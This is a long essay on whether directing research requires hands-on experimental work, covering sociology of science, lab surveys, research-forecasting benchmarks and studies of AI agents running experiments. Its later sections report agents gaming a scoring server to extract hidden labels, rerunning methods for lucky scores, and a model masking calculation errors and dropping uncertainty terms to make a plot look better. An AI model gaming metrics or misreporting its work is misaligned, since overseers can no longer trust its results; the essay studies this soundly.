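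A director doesn't need to know how to file an electrode if she employs someone who does, but she may still have to decide whether to give up on a project. One British group built what they believed was an exact copy of a working laser, and stopped when it failed and they couldn't see why. Another scientist told Collins that the big lasers worked perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. If that is right, and the days are independent, a sound laser would fail five days in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵). A director who cancelled the project after five failed days would often be abandoning a sound laser. But she could learn the one-in-five figure by asking a builder, as Collins did, so even for this decision she could get some of the judgment from conversation.

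Knowing about an experiment without having done it may not be enough to teach others how to do it. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins reports that no scientist succeeded in building the laser he studied with help from a "middle man" who knew about it but had not built one.

Tacit knowledge can also be easier to write down than Polanyi's cyclist suggests. For about twenty years, Western physicists could not reproduce Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, a possible material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, stresses that personal contact helped them eventually succeed, but also suggests that scientists could help others repeat such work by adding a little to their reports. *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial in Nature, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

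AI researchers have an advantage over the laser builders because they can copy code exactly. But an exact copy includes the useless parts too, and researchers can still be wrong about which parts matter, as the comparison of TRPO and PPO showed.

### Managers who did the work in another field

Managers of large physics projects sometimes come from a different branch of physics. Collins and Gary Sanders, himself a manager of such projects, used the term *referred expertise* for what these managers bring, which is expertise gained in one field and applied indirectly in another (2007). A physicist who has built particle detectors and then takes charge of a telescope can't design its mirrors, but she knows what it is like to depend on an untested part, and roughly how much to trust a specialist's estimate of when it will be ready.

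If referred expertise is enough, a director needs hands-on experience of similar work, but not of the work she directs. An AI researcher who trained models by hand in 2020 could then go on directing experiments long after the methods had changed. Referred expertise would not help a newcomer who had never done hands-on work in any field.

Collins's 2015 test shows that little technical knowledge carries over by itself from one subject to another. The astronomers and astrophysicists had contributory expertise in a neighbouring subject and some contact with gravitational-wave research. The top scorer among them had heard seminars and read papers for review committees, and he said the questions about noise made some sense to him because he was an experimenter too. Yet the group averaged 19, only two points above the social scientists. They might still have managed a gravitational-wave project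 well, since the test didn't cover schedules or when to doubt a colleague, but they would have needed someone like Collins's physicists to tell them whether a technical answer was right.

### Laboratories that kept their leaders at the bench

Some research institutes have deliberately departed from the usual arrangement by having group leaders run experiments themselves. When the Howard Hughes Medical Institute planned its Janelia campus in Virginia, it expected group leaders to keep doing experiments. Gerald Rubin, Janelia's first director, modeled it mainly on Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. Senior scientists at both worked at the bench alongside their juniors, which Rubin told Harvard Magazine led to excellent communication and mentoring. He described the two laboratories' results as "offscale".

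Those results are poor evidence for the value of bench work in particular. Rubin listed several other features the laboratories shared, including small groups, internal funding, good shared facilities and limited tenure. He also started from two famous successes, so nobody knows how many institutes had the same features and achieved little.

Rubin and O'Shea, in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, explain after the campus's first twelve years why it keeps its research groups small. New university professors soon give up hands-on research because they have to write grant applications, teach and manage, and some find this early change counterproductive. Leaders of small groups have time to work at the bench, and they need to collaborate. Janelia then had 190 people in 41 laboratories, fewer than five for each leader. Some senior scientists had come because they wanted to do experiments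 again.

Rubin and O'Shea report impressive output from Janelia. For example, it had sent its fluorescent dyes to more than 900 laboratories, and three papers on its calcium sensors, proteins that light up when a nerve cell is active, had more than 3,600 citations. But Rubin and O'Shea credit much of this impact to "project teams", which they set up because the small laboratories often could not expand such work enough. A project scientist runs each team with advice from group leaders and senior managers, and almost all of its members are permanent scientific staff. So some of Janelia's best-known products came partly from a more conventional division of labour, though the teams usually started from tools that the small laboratories had developed.

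Janelia's scientists also do not have to write grants or teach, and it recruits only people who want to work this way. Rubin and O'Shea admit that its impact will be hard to compare with that of university laboratories, even after another decade.

### What Japanese biology laboratories show

The study of Japanese laboratories comes closer to isolating the effect of bench work. Sotaro Shibayama and his colleagues sent a questionnaire to 900 biology professors in 2010, and 396 replied. They asked whether the professor, the junior researchers and the PhD students played no role (0), a supporting role (1) or a leading role (2) in each of six tasks, from choosing a subject to writing the paper. They then compared the answers with the number of papers each laboratory published from 2007 to 2011 and the citations to them, per staff member.

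About half the professors played a leading part in execution, meaning doing experiments and analysing data. Across all the laboratories, this made no detectable difference to citations. The researchers then classed laboratories as basic if their professors described their goals as mostly basic research, and as applied otherwise. The table gives the estimated difference in output for each one-point increase in the professor's involvement, such as from supporting to leading. The percentages are converted from the logarithmic estimates in the 2013 version of the study, with 95% ranges in brackets.

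| Type of laboratory | Citations per staff member | Papers per staff member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic (156) | +59% (+16% to +118%) | +23% (+1% to +50%) |
| Applied (136) | −32% (−48% to −11%) | −24% (−37% to −8%) |

The estimates adjust for the field, budget, university rank, the professor's research hours and the professor's citations before running a laboratory. The published version, *Organizational design of University laboratories* (Shibayama, Baba and Walsh, 2015), reaches the same general conclusion that overlapping roles are associated with higher productivity in basic research and separate roles with higher productivity in applied research.

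These differences are large, but the ranges are wide, and the researchers warn that they can't rule out reverse causation. A professor whose laboratory is doing well may have more freedom to spend time at the bench. The survey also asked about roles in 2010, after many of the papers had appeared.

The professors interviewed gave two main reasons for staying at the bench. They can spot a junior colleague's mistake before it wastes weeks, and they keep up with new techniques. One said that professors who only manage quite often misread results and give "silly instructions", which their staff tend to follow, especially if the professor is famous. The survey can't separate the two reasons, because a professor at the bench gets both benefits. If the benefit comes from catching mistakes early, someone directing AI agents might get it by looking through run logs every day, but if it comes from using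 the techniques, they would have to run some experiments themselves.

Shibayama and colleagues expected basic research to benefit more from professors' bench work because it is exploratory, and researchers have to change their plans as results come in. An AI laboratory that asks agents to improve a known method on a fixed test is probably closer to the applied case, where the professors who stayed away from the bench did better. A laboratory that studies why a model behaves strangely is closer to basic research.

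Everyone who answered the survey was a full professor with a recent research grant. Nearly all must have spent years on experiments before they ran a laboratory, so the study compares people who kept doing experiments with people who cut back, and includes nobody who never did them. It is evidence about exercising and maintaining judgment, and for applied research it favours the view that judgment can be separated from hands-on work.

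The professors who stayed away from the bench also had help making research judgments. A typical laboratory had two or three junior researchers with hands-on experience, besides its PhD students. In the basic laboratories, citations per staff member were about 52% higher for each one-point increase in how much these junior researchers helped with planning. The figure was 43% in the applied laboratories, though that estimate is less certain. The gain seems to have depended on experience. In basic research, when junior researchers already had a leading part in planning, giving PhD students a leading part too added nothing and may have done harm. One professor remembered a student who was obsessed with an unpromising idea and would not drop it until other people's papers proved it wrong.

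## How well can research be judged from a written description?

The professors in the Japanese survey could see experiments in person, but someone directing AI agents mostly reads a proposal before the experiment and a report after it. If research judgment requires contact with the experimental work, people and models that see only text should judge badly. Several groups have tested this since 2025, but they don't all define good judgment the same way.

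Someone who is good at predicting test scores, or at agreeing with experienced colleagues, may still be bad at choosing worthwhile projects. A director might have to choose between two proposals for making a chatbot flatter its users less, one that changes the training data and one that adds an instruction to every conversation. She could predict which will score better on a set of flattery tests and check by running both, or predict which her experienced colleagues would pick and check by asking them. But she wants the project that will prove to have been worth doing, and she may have to wait years to find out which it was. The instruction might win on the tests even though her colleagues prefer changing the training data, and in two years both might be useless because new models no longer flatter anyone.

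### Predicting which idea will win

In an early result from neuroscience, language models beat human experts on BrainBench (Luo and colleagues, 2025), a test of telling a published abstract from a version with altered results. But readers of these abstracts can check whether the findings fit the method, which someone choosing an experiment can't do because there are no findings yet. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) call the task easy in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, since even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80%.

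Their own test is harder. They collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and left the results out of the descriptions. The task is to predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarises related papers. It was correct on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

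For comparison, 25 researchers in natural-language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text) judged 45 of the pairs, with five people judging each pair. About two-thirds of them had published on the topic they were judging. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Wen and colleagues call this a large margin, but if the two scores were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The experts' poor result is more striking than the system's score, but it is also uncertain, with a 95% range from about 35% to 63%.

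The experts didn't agree much either. Each of them sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people voting by coin toss would do so 69% of the time. The chance rate is above 50% because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

Models without the special training scored close to 50%, which the researchers treat as guessing, but their scoring method makes this uncertain. They asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked a model wrong if it changed its answer. Random guessing each time would score only 25%, so a model that scores 52% may have some ability to judge the ideas but also be influenced by their order.

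The amount of detail mattered too. On 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42.0% unaided, 38.8% when given the abstracts of related papers, and 53.0% when given summaries of the whole papers. The abstracts made it favour older ideas. A director who reads only abstracts might be misled in a similar way, though nobody has run this comparison on people.

Fine-tuned models may have learned a shortcut, such as preferring whatever looks new or complicated. Wen and colleagues looked for hundreds of such shortcuts and found that their system did better when the shortcut led to the right answer (81.3%) than when it didn't (68.5%), so shortcuts probably explain some but not all of its success. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat the leading general models at a similar task.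 However, it uses only public leaderboards in language processing and doesn't measure whether the forecasts help anyone choose ideas.

A forecaster can also read records of earlier experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 records from nine research setups, which had used more than 171,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Each record describes a change to a standard recipe, such as a new mixture of training data, and the gain or loss that followed. They asked language models to predict the effects of other changes, then compared the predicted ranking with the measured one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

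When Claude Opus 5 read only a description of the setup and the change, its correlation averaged 0.506 across five setups. When it could also read records from the same setup, the average rose to 0.774. In one setup, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, whereas adding the records at low effort increased it to 0.892. Among the 13 models tested in that setup, the worst one with the records did better than the best one without them.

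Knowing how earlier experiments had turned out helped the model far more than reasoning harder did, but it got that knowledge by reading and had run no experiments itself. This supports a modified version of the claim that judgment needs contact with the work, in which reading about past results can provide that contact. Some of the benefit carried over to new setups. With 244 records from other pretraining setups and none from the one in question, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

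Results from other setups can also mislead. Most changes involving Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training, had helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past experiments predicted that a new Muon variant would also help in the Nanochat setup. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made its results worse. Claude predicted the loss almost exactly without any records of past experiments, presumably because it took into account the description of Nanochat's existing recipe. That prediction required a description with more detail than "we tried a Muon variant."

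A forecaster can rank most ideas correctly and still miss the best one, so Wang and colleagues also had the model choose 3 of 16 candidates and measured how much gain it lost by missing the best one. Giving the model records from the same setup cut this loss by 58.2% on average. These results are useful for tactical judgment, where the recipe and the metric are already fixed, but not for judging whether the metric is worth improving.

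### Agreeing with experienced researchers

Many proposals can't be checked against a benchmark, so researchers have to compare a judge with other judges. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal and scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

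Before discussion, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance. When one of them preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other discussion pair had the same preference 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance when ties are excluded. Agreement did not improve after discussion (49%). Among judgments in which a researcher had reported strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, the latter based on about 60 comparisons.

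The final benchmark contains 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher, after discussion, scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agree with these labels about 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues also give a more conventional estimate of 83%, but it covers only 50 of the 92 comparisons. Both figures measure agreement on the clearest cases, and a director's hard choices are probably more like the comparisons the filter removed.

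Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 comparisons. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, but if all 19 had been guessing independently, the top score would also have averaged about 60%. The 19 scores averaged 52% and varied about as much as they would have under guessing. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

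The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also uncertain, because four proposals appear in ten comparisons each and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. In the 52 comparisons without those four proposals, the researchers' agreement falls to 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%.

The recorded discussions help explain why researchers disagree about a written proposal. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the text, and in 9%, one didn't know about earlier work. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. An experiment might settle those disagreements, but it would not settle another 21%, in which the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease of completion.

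Fable 5 seems to have weighed these qualities differently from the researchers. When it was asked separately which proposal in each pair was more novel, its answers correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36) but hardly at all with its own preferences (0.12). It may have recognised novelty and given it too little weight, or the researchers may have given it too much. The benchmark can't show which, because its labels record what the researchers preferred, not how the projects turned out.

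Baig and colleagues also slipped two AI-written proposals, chosen from 40, into a real selection meeting in December 2025. One came last and the other came 37th of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written either. Two proposals are too few to prove much, but a model can evidently write one that experienced readers take for ordinary.

### Ratings before and after the experiment

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether such proposals are any good once someone carries them out. They paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models, taken from their earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, in which experts had rated ideas by people and by an AI system without knowing which were which. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea from it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each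 project and wrote a short paper. A second panel, of 58 experts, reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

These are the average ratings, from 1 to 10, for 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
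| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, reviewers clearly preferred the AI ideas. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, although with only 43 ideas these differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference is statistically significant on all four measures. A director who had funded the top-rated ideas would have favoured the AI ideas, whose advantage disappeared after the experiments.

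The first ratings were also a poor guide to which ideas were better within each group. The correlation between the overall ratings before and after was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones, though the samples are too small to rule out a moderate correlation. Most of the second panel had not been on the first, and the first round of scoring for TASTE showed that two researchers can disagree widely about the same document. So the weak correlations reflect disagreement between reviewers as well as the difficulty of foreseeing results.

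Si and colleagues compared the two panels' reviews. The first panel often assumed that the method would work. One reviewer wrote that the paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded and might not exist otherwise. The second panel, which had the results, also raised problems that the first had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing baselines and high computing costs. A careful reader could have seen some of these in the proposals.

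The second panel hadn't run the experiments either. They read a four-page paper and could look at the code. The study therefore shows that people judge research better from written results than from a written plan, but it gives no direct evidence that judges have to run the experiments themselves.

The researchers who carried out the ideas found problems that a reader could easily miss. One AI idea called for a dataset that does not exist, and another relied on two datasets that lacked the information the experiment needed. A reviewer could have found this out by looking up every dataset, but whoever had to load the data was bound to notice. Six AI ideas proposed having human experts or native speakers evaluate the outputs, a plan that at least one reviewer was enthusiastic about. The researchers who carried out those ideas used automatic scoring instead, to save time and money. Si and colleagues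 found that even without those six, the scores of the AI ideas fell further than those of the human ideas.

Wen and colleagues tested their forecasting system on these projects before the results were public. The system predicted whether each new idea would beat its baseline, and it was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Since many new ideas fail, it would also help to know the score from always predicting that the baseline would win.

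### Training models to have taste

Citations come closer than a benchmark score to measuring whether a project was worth doing. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and use citations to measure impact. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other. They showed models each pair's titles and abstracts and rewarded them for choosing the more cited paper.

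After training, a model from the Qwen3 family improved from 69.7% to 82.7% on the task it was trained for, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much more general system. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended.

But these were abstracts of finished papers, which usually include the results, and a director choosing between proposals doesn't have results yet. The papers from 2025 had also had little time to collect citations, so accuracy on them shows that the model can predict early attention rather than lasting value. Attention depends on the popularity of a subject as well as the quality of the work. In one case that Tong and colleagues present as a success, the model's reasoning for its correct choice was that training algorithms stay relevant longer than methods for generating data. That is a sensible way to predict citations,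 but a researcher who used it to choose a topic could still choose a bad project within it.

Tong and colleagues used the trained judge to train a second model, which proposes new ideas. They report that its ideas have higher potential impact than those of models without the training, but the ideas have no citations yet. Given how far the ratings of AI ideas fell in the study by Si and colleagues, it is better to wait until somebody carries these ideas out before judging their impact. A model rewarded for high scores from a judge may also learn to write abstracts that resemble those of highly cited papers.

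### Choosing the next step from the record

A proposal shows its reader very little of the work, much less than a record of a session in progress, which includes the results so far. Models read such records in Anthropic's test of next steps, described earlier. At moments when the researcher had taken a detour, another Claude preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time.

The company also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had already been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This answers the objection that Claude might simply favour suggestions from Claude. It also shows how much the 64% figure depends on the choice of moments. If both figures applied to one model, and a fifth of the moments in ordinary work were detours, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion about 29% of the time (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%).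 It would prefer the model's suggestion more than half the time only if detours made up over two-thirds of the moments. A suggestion that the judge doesn't prefer may still be about as good as the researcher's step.

A researcher who asked the model for advice at every step would therefore need to know when to take it, and she presumably wouldn't know when she was on a detour. The advice could still be useful if she treated it as a reason to reconsider what she was doing.

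The judge could see where the researcher's step had led but had to estimate where the model's would have led. A plausible suggestion might have failed for a reason that emerged only when somebody tried it, as happened with the AI ideas that called for unusable datasets. The test measures whether a step looks better in hindsight, which is useful evidence about tactical judgment but doesn't show that the step would have worked. Agents that carry out whole projects provide a more direct test.

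### Could a person learn from text in the same way?

None of these studies compares researchers who run experiments with people who never have. Most of the experts who scored 48.9% had published on the subject, but whatever hands-on experience they had did not enable them to pick winners from summaries. This suggests that such experience is not enough to judge a proposal, but leaves open whether people need it for other tasks, such as spotting what is wrong with a report of results.

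The fine-tuned model's 77% accuracy shows that the descriptions, together with the earlier literature, contain information about which idea will win. A person may not be able to extract it, though not always because there are too many examples. At the experts' pace of 9.1 minutes per pair, someone could work through all 6,000 training pairs in 910 hours, or about half a year of full-time work, but the 720,341 pairs of papers would take six years at one minute each.

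A more serious difference is the learner's existing knowledge and reasoning ability. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, on the same 6,000 pairs, it improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because of its stronger reasoning and more recent knowledge of research. A newcomer who has read a few hundred papers might improve as little as GPT-3.5 did.

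The model's skill would also be hard to teach. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0% when the researchers trained it on the bare answers, but 48.0% when they trained it to write out its reasoning first, using its own explanations that had led to correct answers. The higher-scoring version doesn't supply reasons that a newcomer could study. A director can use its predictions to decide which experiment to run first, but after a year of doing so she might be no better at predicting results herself.

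Researchers could test this on people quite cheaply. They could give one group of newcomers several hundred pairs of ideas with the answers, have another group spend the same time running experiments, and then test both on new pairs and on reports with planted faults. If the readers did as well as the experimenters on both tests, that would be good evidence that people can acquire at least this much judgment from text. But someone would still have to run the experiments that supply the answers, as someone did for all 6,000 of GPT-4.1's training pairs.

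## What has happened when AI agents ran the experiments?

AI agents can now run such experiments from start to finish, and several groups have published the results. The groups differed in how much of the judgment they left to the agents. The agents did best where people had already decided what would count as success.

### When people choose the problem and the score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*, which is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

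In the main version of the task, a model compares two chatbot replies and predicts which is better. The weak teacher labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the strong model (the student) learns from those labels. The metric is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If the student reaches 70% with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.5.

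Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours over five days, cost about $18,000, and reached 0.97. They proposed the ideas, trained the models, analysed the results and shared findings on a common forum. The comparison favours the agents, though that may not matter to a laboratory that only wants the problem solved. Two people can't work 800 hours in a week, and the researchers were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones.

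People made many of the important decisions before the agents started. According to Anthropic's project summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers chose the problem because its single objective score made it unusually well suited to automation. They picked models small enough to train in under two hours. They kept the correct labels away from the agents and tried to remove patterns that would let a model guess the answers. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score.

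The agents performed worse when given more detailed instructions. They rushed into full training runs when the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps, but otherwise tested an idea with little compute before committing to it. In this setting, the agents' tactical judgment was better than the workflow people had written for them, although this finding comes from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

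The agents also looked for ways to cheat. They could submit predictions to a server for a PGR as often as they liked, so some changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random seeds and kept the best. On a coding task, where the student was supposed to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the program instead. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. Detecting them requires someone to look at how a method works, because a score obtained by running the program looks the same as one obtained by learning from the teacher.

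Performance on new data is a better test of a method than the score the agents were trying to raise. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

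Anthropic's summary calls the method tried in production the agents' "most effective method". But the full write-up by Wen and colleagues gives its PGR as 0.78, well below the best method's. A director who read only the summary would think the best method had failed in production, though the researchers had not tried it there.

Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste. This is plausible when an experiment takes two hours and gets a score immediately, but less so for choosing among directions whose value will take a year to emerge, because nobody can try hundreds of them. The quality of the score also matters more when agents try hundreds of ideas, because they are likely to find its weaknesses. Anthropic similarly says that the bottleneck could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

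### Agents against 28 safety researchers

A later project used several scores at once, which makes cheating harder. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work in parallel to try to fix each of ten faults in models' behaviour, such as deception and *sycophancy* (here meaning agreement with a user's false belief). Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

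The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes the whole gap on one benchmark and none of it on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't win by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

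The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for *reward hacking*, or exploiting a flawed measure of a goal). For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. When agents optimised only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over to unseen ones, so the results depended heavily on people choosing a good set of benchmarks.

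For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Anthropic cautions that this is not really a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' result is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good, the top one would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value by luck. For deception, Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the human figure is the average of six ideas. According to the text beside the chart, the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

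Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas help as a starting point. They started each of 30 new runs with one researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This seems to conflict with the April project, in which different starting points helped a lot. The difference may be that the later agents began with a survey of published research, so they already had the benefit of other people's judgment. On sycophancy, 98% of these agents' methods used one published technique. Removing the survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, though Chen and colleagues ran that comparison only once.

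To make the methods easier to inspect, the project had the agent write a short paper describing its method before each training run. The agent could not change this description after seeing the result. Another AI system compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper omitted an important detail. After the runs, an AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39. In most of those cases, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance.

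In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is more encouraging than the April attempt on a production model, but the score came from the kind of automated audit that the agent had been trying to satisfy. Chen and colleagues also point out that agents working this way have nothing to optimise when a fault is so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for it.

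### A physicist who only typed instructions

Most research has no such score, so somebody has to judge the work itself. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, tried to do that without doing any of the work himself. In an account published by Anthropic in March 2026, he describes directing Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation over two weeks. He gave it only text instructions. He did not edit files or paste in his own calculations, though he allowed himself to paste in calculations from other language models.

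The calculation concerned the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. Physicists describe the shape of this debris with a number called the C-parameter, and their usual approximations break down at one point in its distribution. Schwartz wanted a prediction that worked there. He chose the problem because the physics was understood in principle and he was confident he could do the calculation himself. When he asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, they all failed.

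Schwartz therefore had the models draw up a plan of 102 tasks, which Claude worked through in order. After three days it had produced a 20-page draft, which soon looked professional. When Schwartz read it carefully, one term looked wrong. He questioned it, and Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". It had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of finding the errors. Schwartz had it correct the mistakes until it said it could find no more.

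Schwartz also asked for a plot with an uncertainty band. Physicists draw one by varying certain scales in the calculation whose exact values are a matter of choice and seeing how much the result changes. Schwartz had asked for three standard kinds of variation, called hard, jet and soft. Claude judged the hard variations too large and dropped them, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother.

Schwartz writes that the plot was "too good", but he does not say exactly what led him to discover the changes. He had already caught Claude altering results, and he knew what a standard uncertainty band should include. Most readers would not have discovered the changes from the plot alone, because the correct version in the final paper looks similar to the false one.

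From then on, Schwartz checked every step. The most serious error was in the formula the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Even he missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was wrong. Once he told Claude which part to rederive from first principles, Claude fixed the formula and recalculated the results.

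Schwartz also had to tell Claude which checks to run. One tested whether the answer stayed the same when an arbitrary scale changed, as it should, and another tested whether the new formula reproduced established results where those results apply. Each check revealed mistakes in the equations or the code. Claude took about five minutes for each, compared with perhaps two weeks for a student. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check the calculations as well. Agreement among the three models was a good sign, but he still found a few cases in which all three had missed the same terms.

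Schwartz estimates that the paper would have taken him three to five months without AI. The project is good evidence that an expert can exercise judgment without executing anything. But he made Claude write out the calculations in much more detail than the paper contained, and he went through them himself rather than relying on summaries. He also had years of experience with such calculations and already knew how to approach the problem. A director with the same access but less knowledge might have approved the second draft.

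### The part of the code that nobody could review

In an essay published by Boston University, a biostatistician describes using AI tools, as part of a project, to build a program that finds research papers, screens them and extracts their summary statistics. The results looked good at first. About an hour later, the statistician looked more closely and found wrong statistics, missing results and mismatched paper identifiers, all of which had passed the model's own quality control.

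The statistician then read the code and found that some of the trouble arose because the AI had misapplied established methods and invented its own approach after a web search. Nothing had alerted the statistician to this choice. The statistician had the experience to recognise it as a poor one, having led the statistical work on more than thirty cardiology studies.

But the program also contained software engineering that the statistician was not trained to review, so although they could open all the code, they could use only some of it to judge whether to trust the result. The statistician's manager and colleagues had little relevant experience either, so they spot-checked the output. Spot checks are useful for catching common errors, but much less useful for finding out why a number is wrong or whether the program will fail on an unusual paper outside the sample.

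### A question, a budget and six days

Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues let agents do much more by themselves in the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents a central question from each of two unpublished conference papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. They then asked the papers' authors to review what the agents wrote.

The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns, without knowing the correct answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

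Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for its own use, further credit for computing, and access to the web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers gave no hints about either question, but they fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

The human reviewers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the detector paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. Yet the agents had handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the crashes to a missing directory. The agents also started with sensible ideas, similar to the ones the human authors had first tried. In five cases, a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

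The agents made their worst decisions while running the experiments. The personality agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. It had meant to compare three, but ignored the other two after some basic success with the first. It tested a few traits that appeared hand-picked, using a small training set whose size and coverage it hardly justified. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using artificial changes to the data, and then argued that no detector of the kind it had been asked for could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

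Low power to detect a working idea makes a null result less informative, just as broken code does. Suppose, with invented figures, that six independent ideas each have a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 74%. If all six fail tests with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, that chance falls to 26%. If the tests have only 30% power, it falls only to 64%, and giving up would be a mistake. A director who reads "all six approaches failed" therefore needs to know how large and realistic the tests were.

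Both agents had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end, but neither started again with a new approach when the reviews were bad. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the detector study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent used up its credit in just over two days and again ran tests that were too weak, although it found a dataset with real changes in it.

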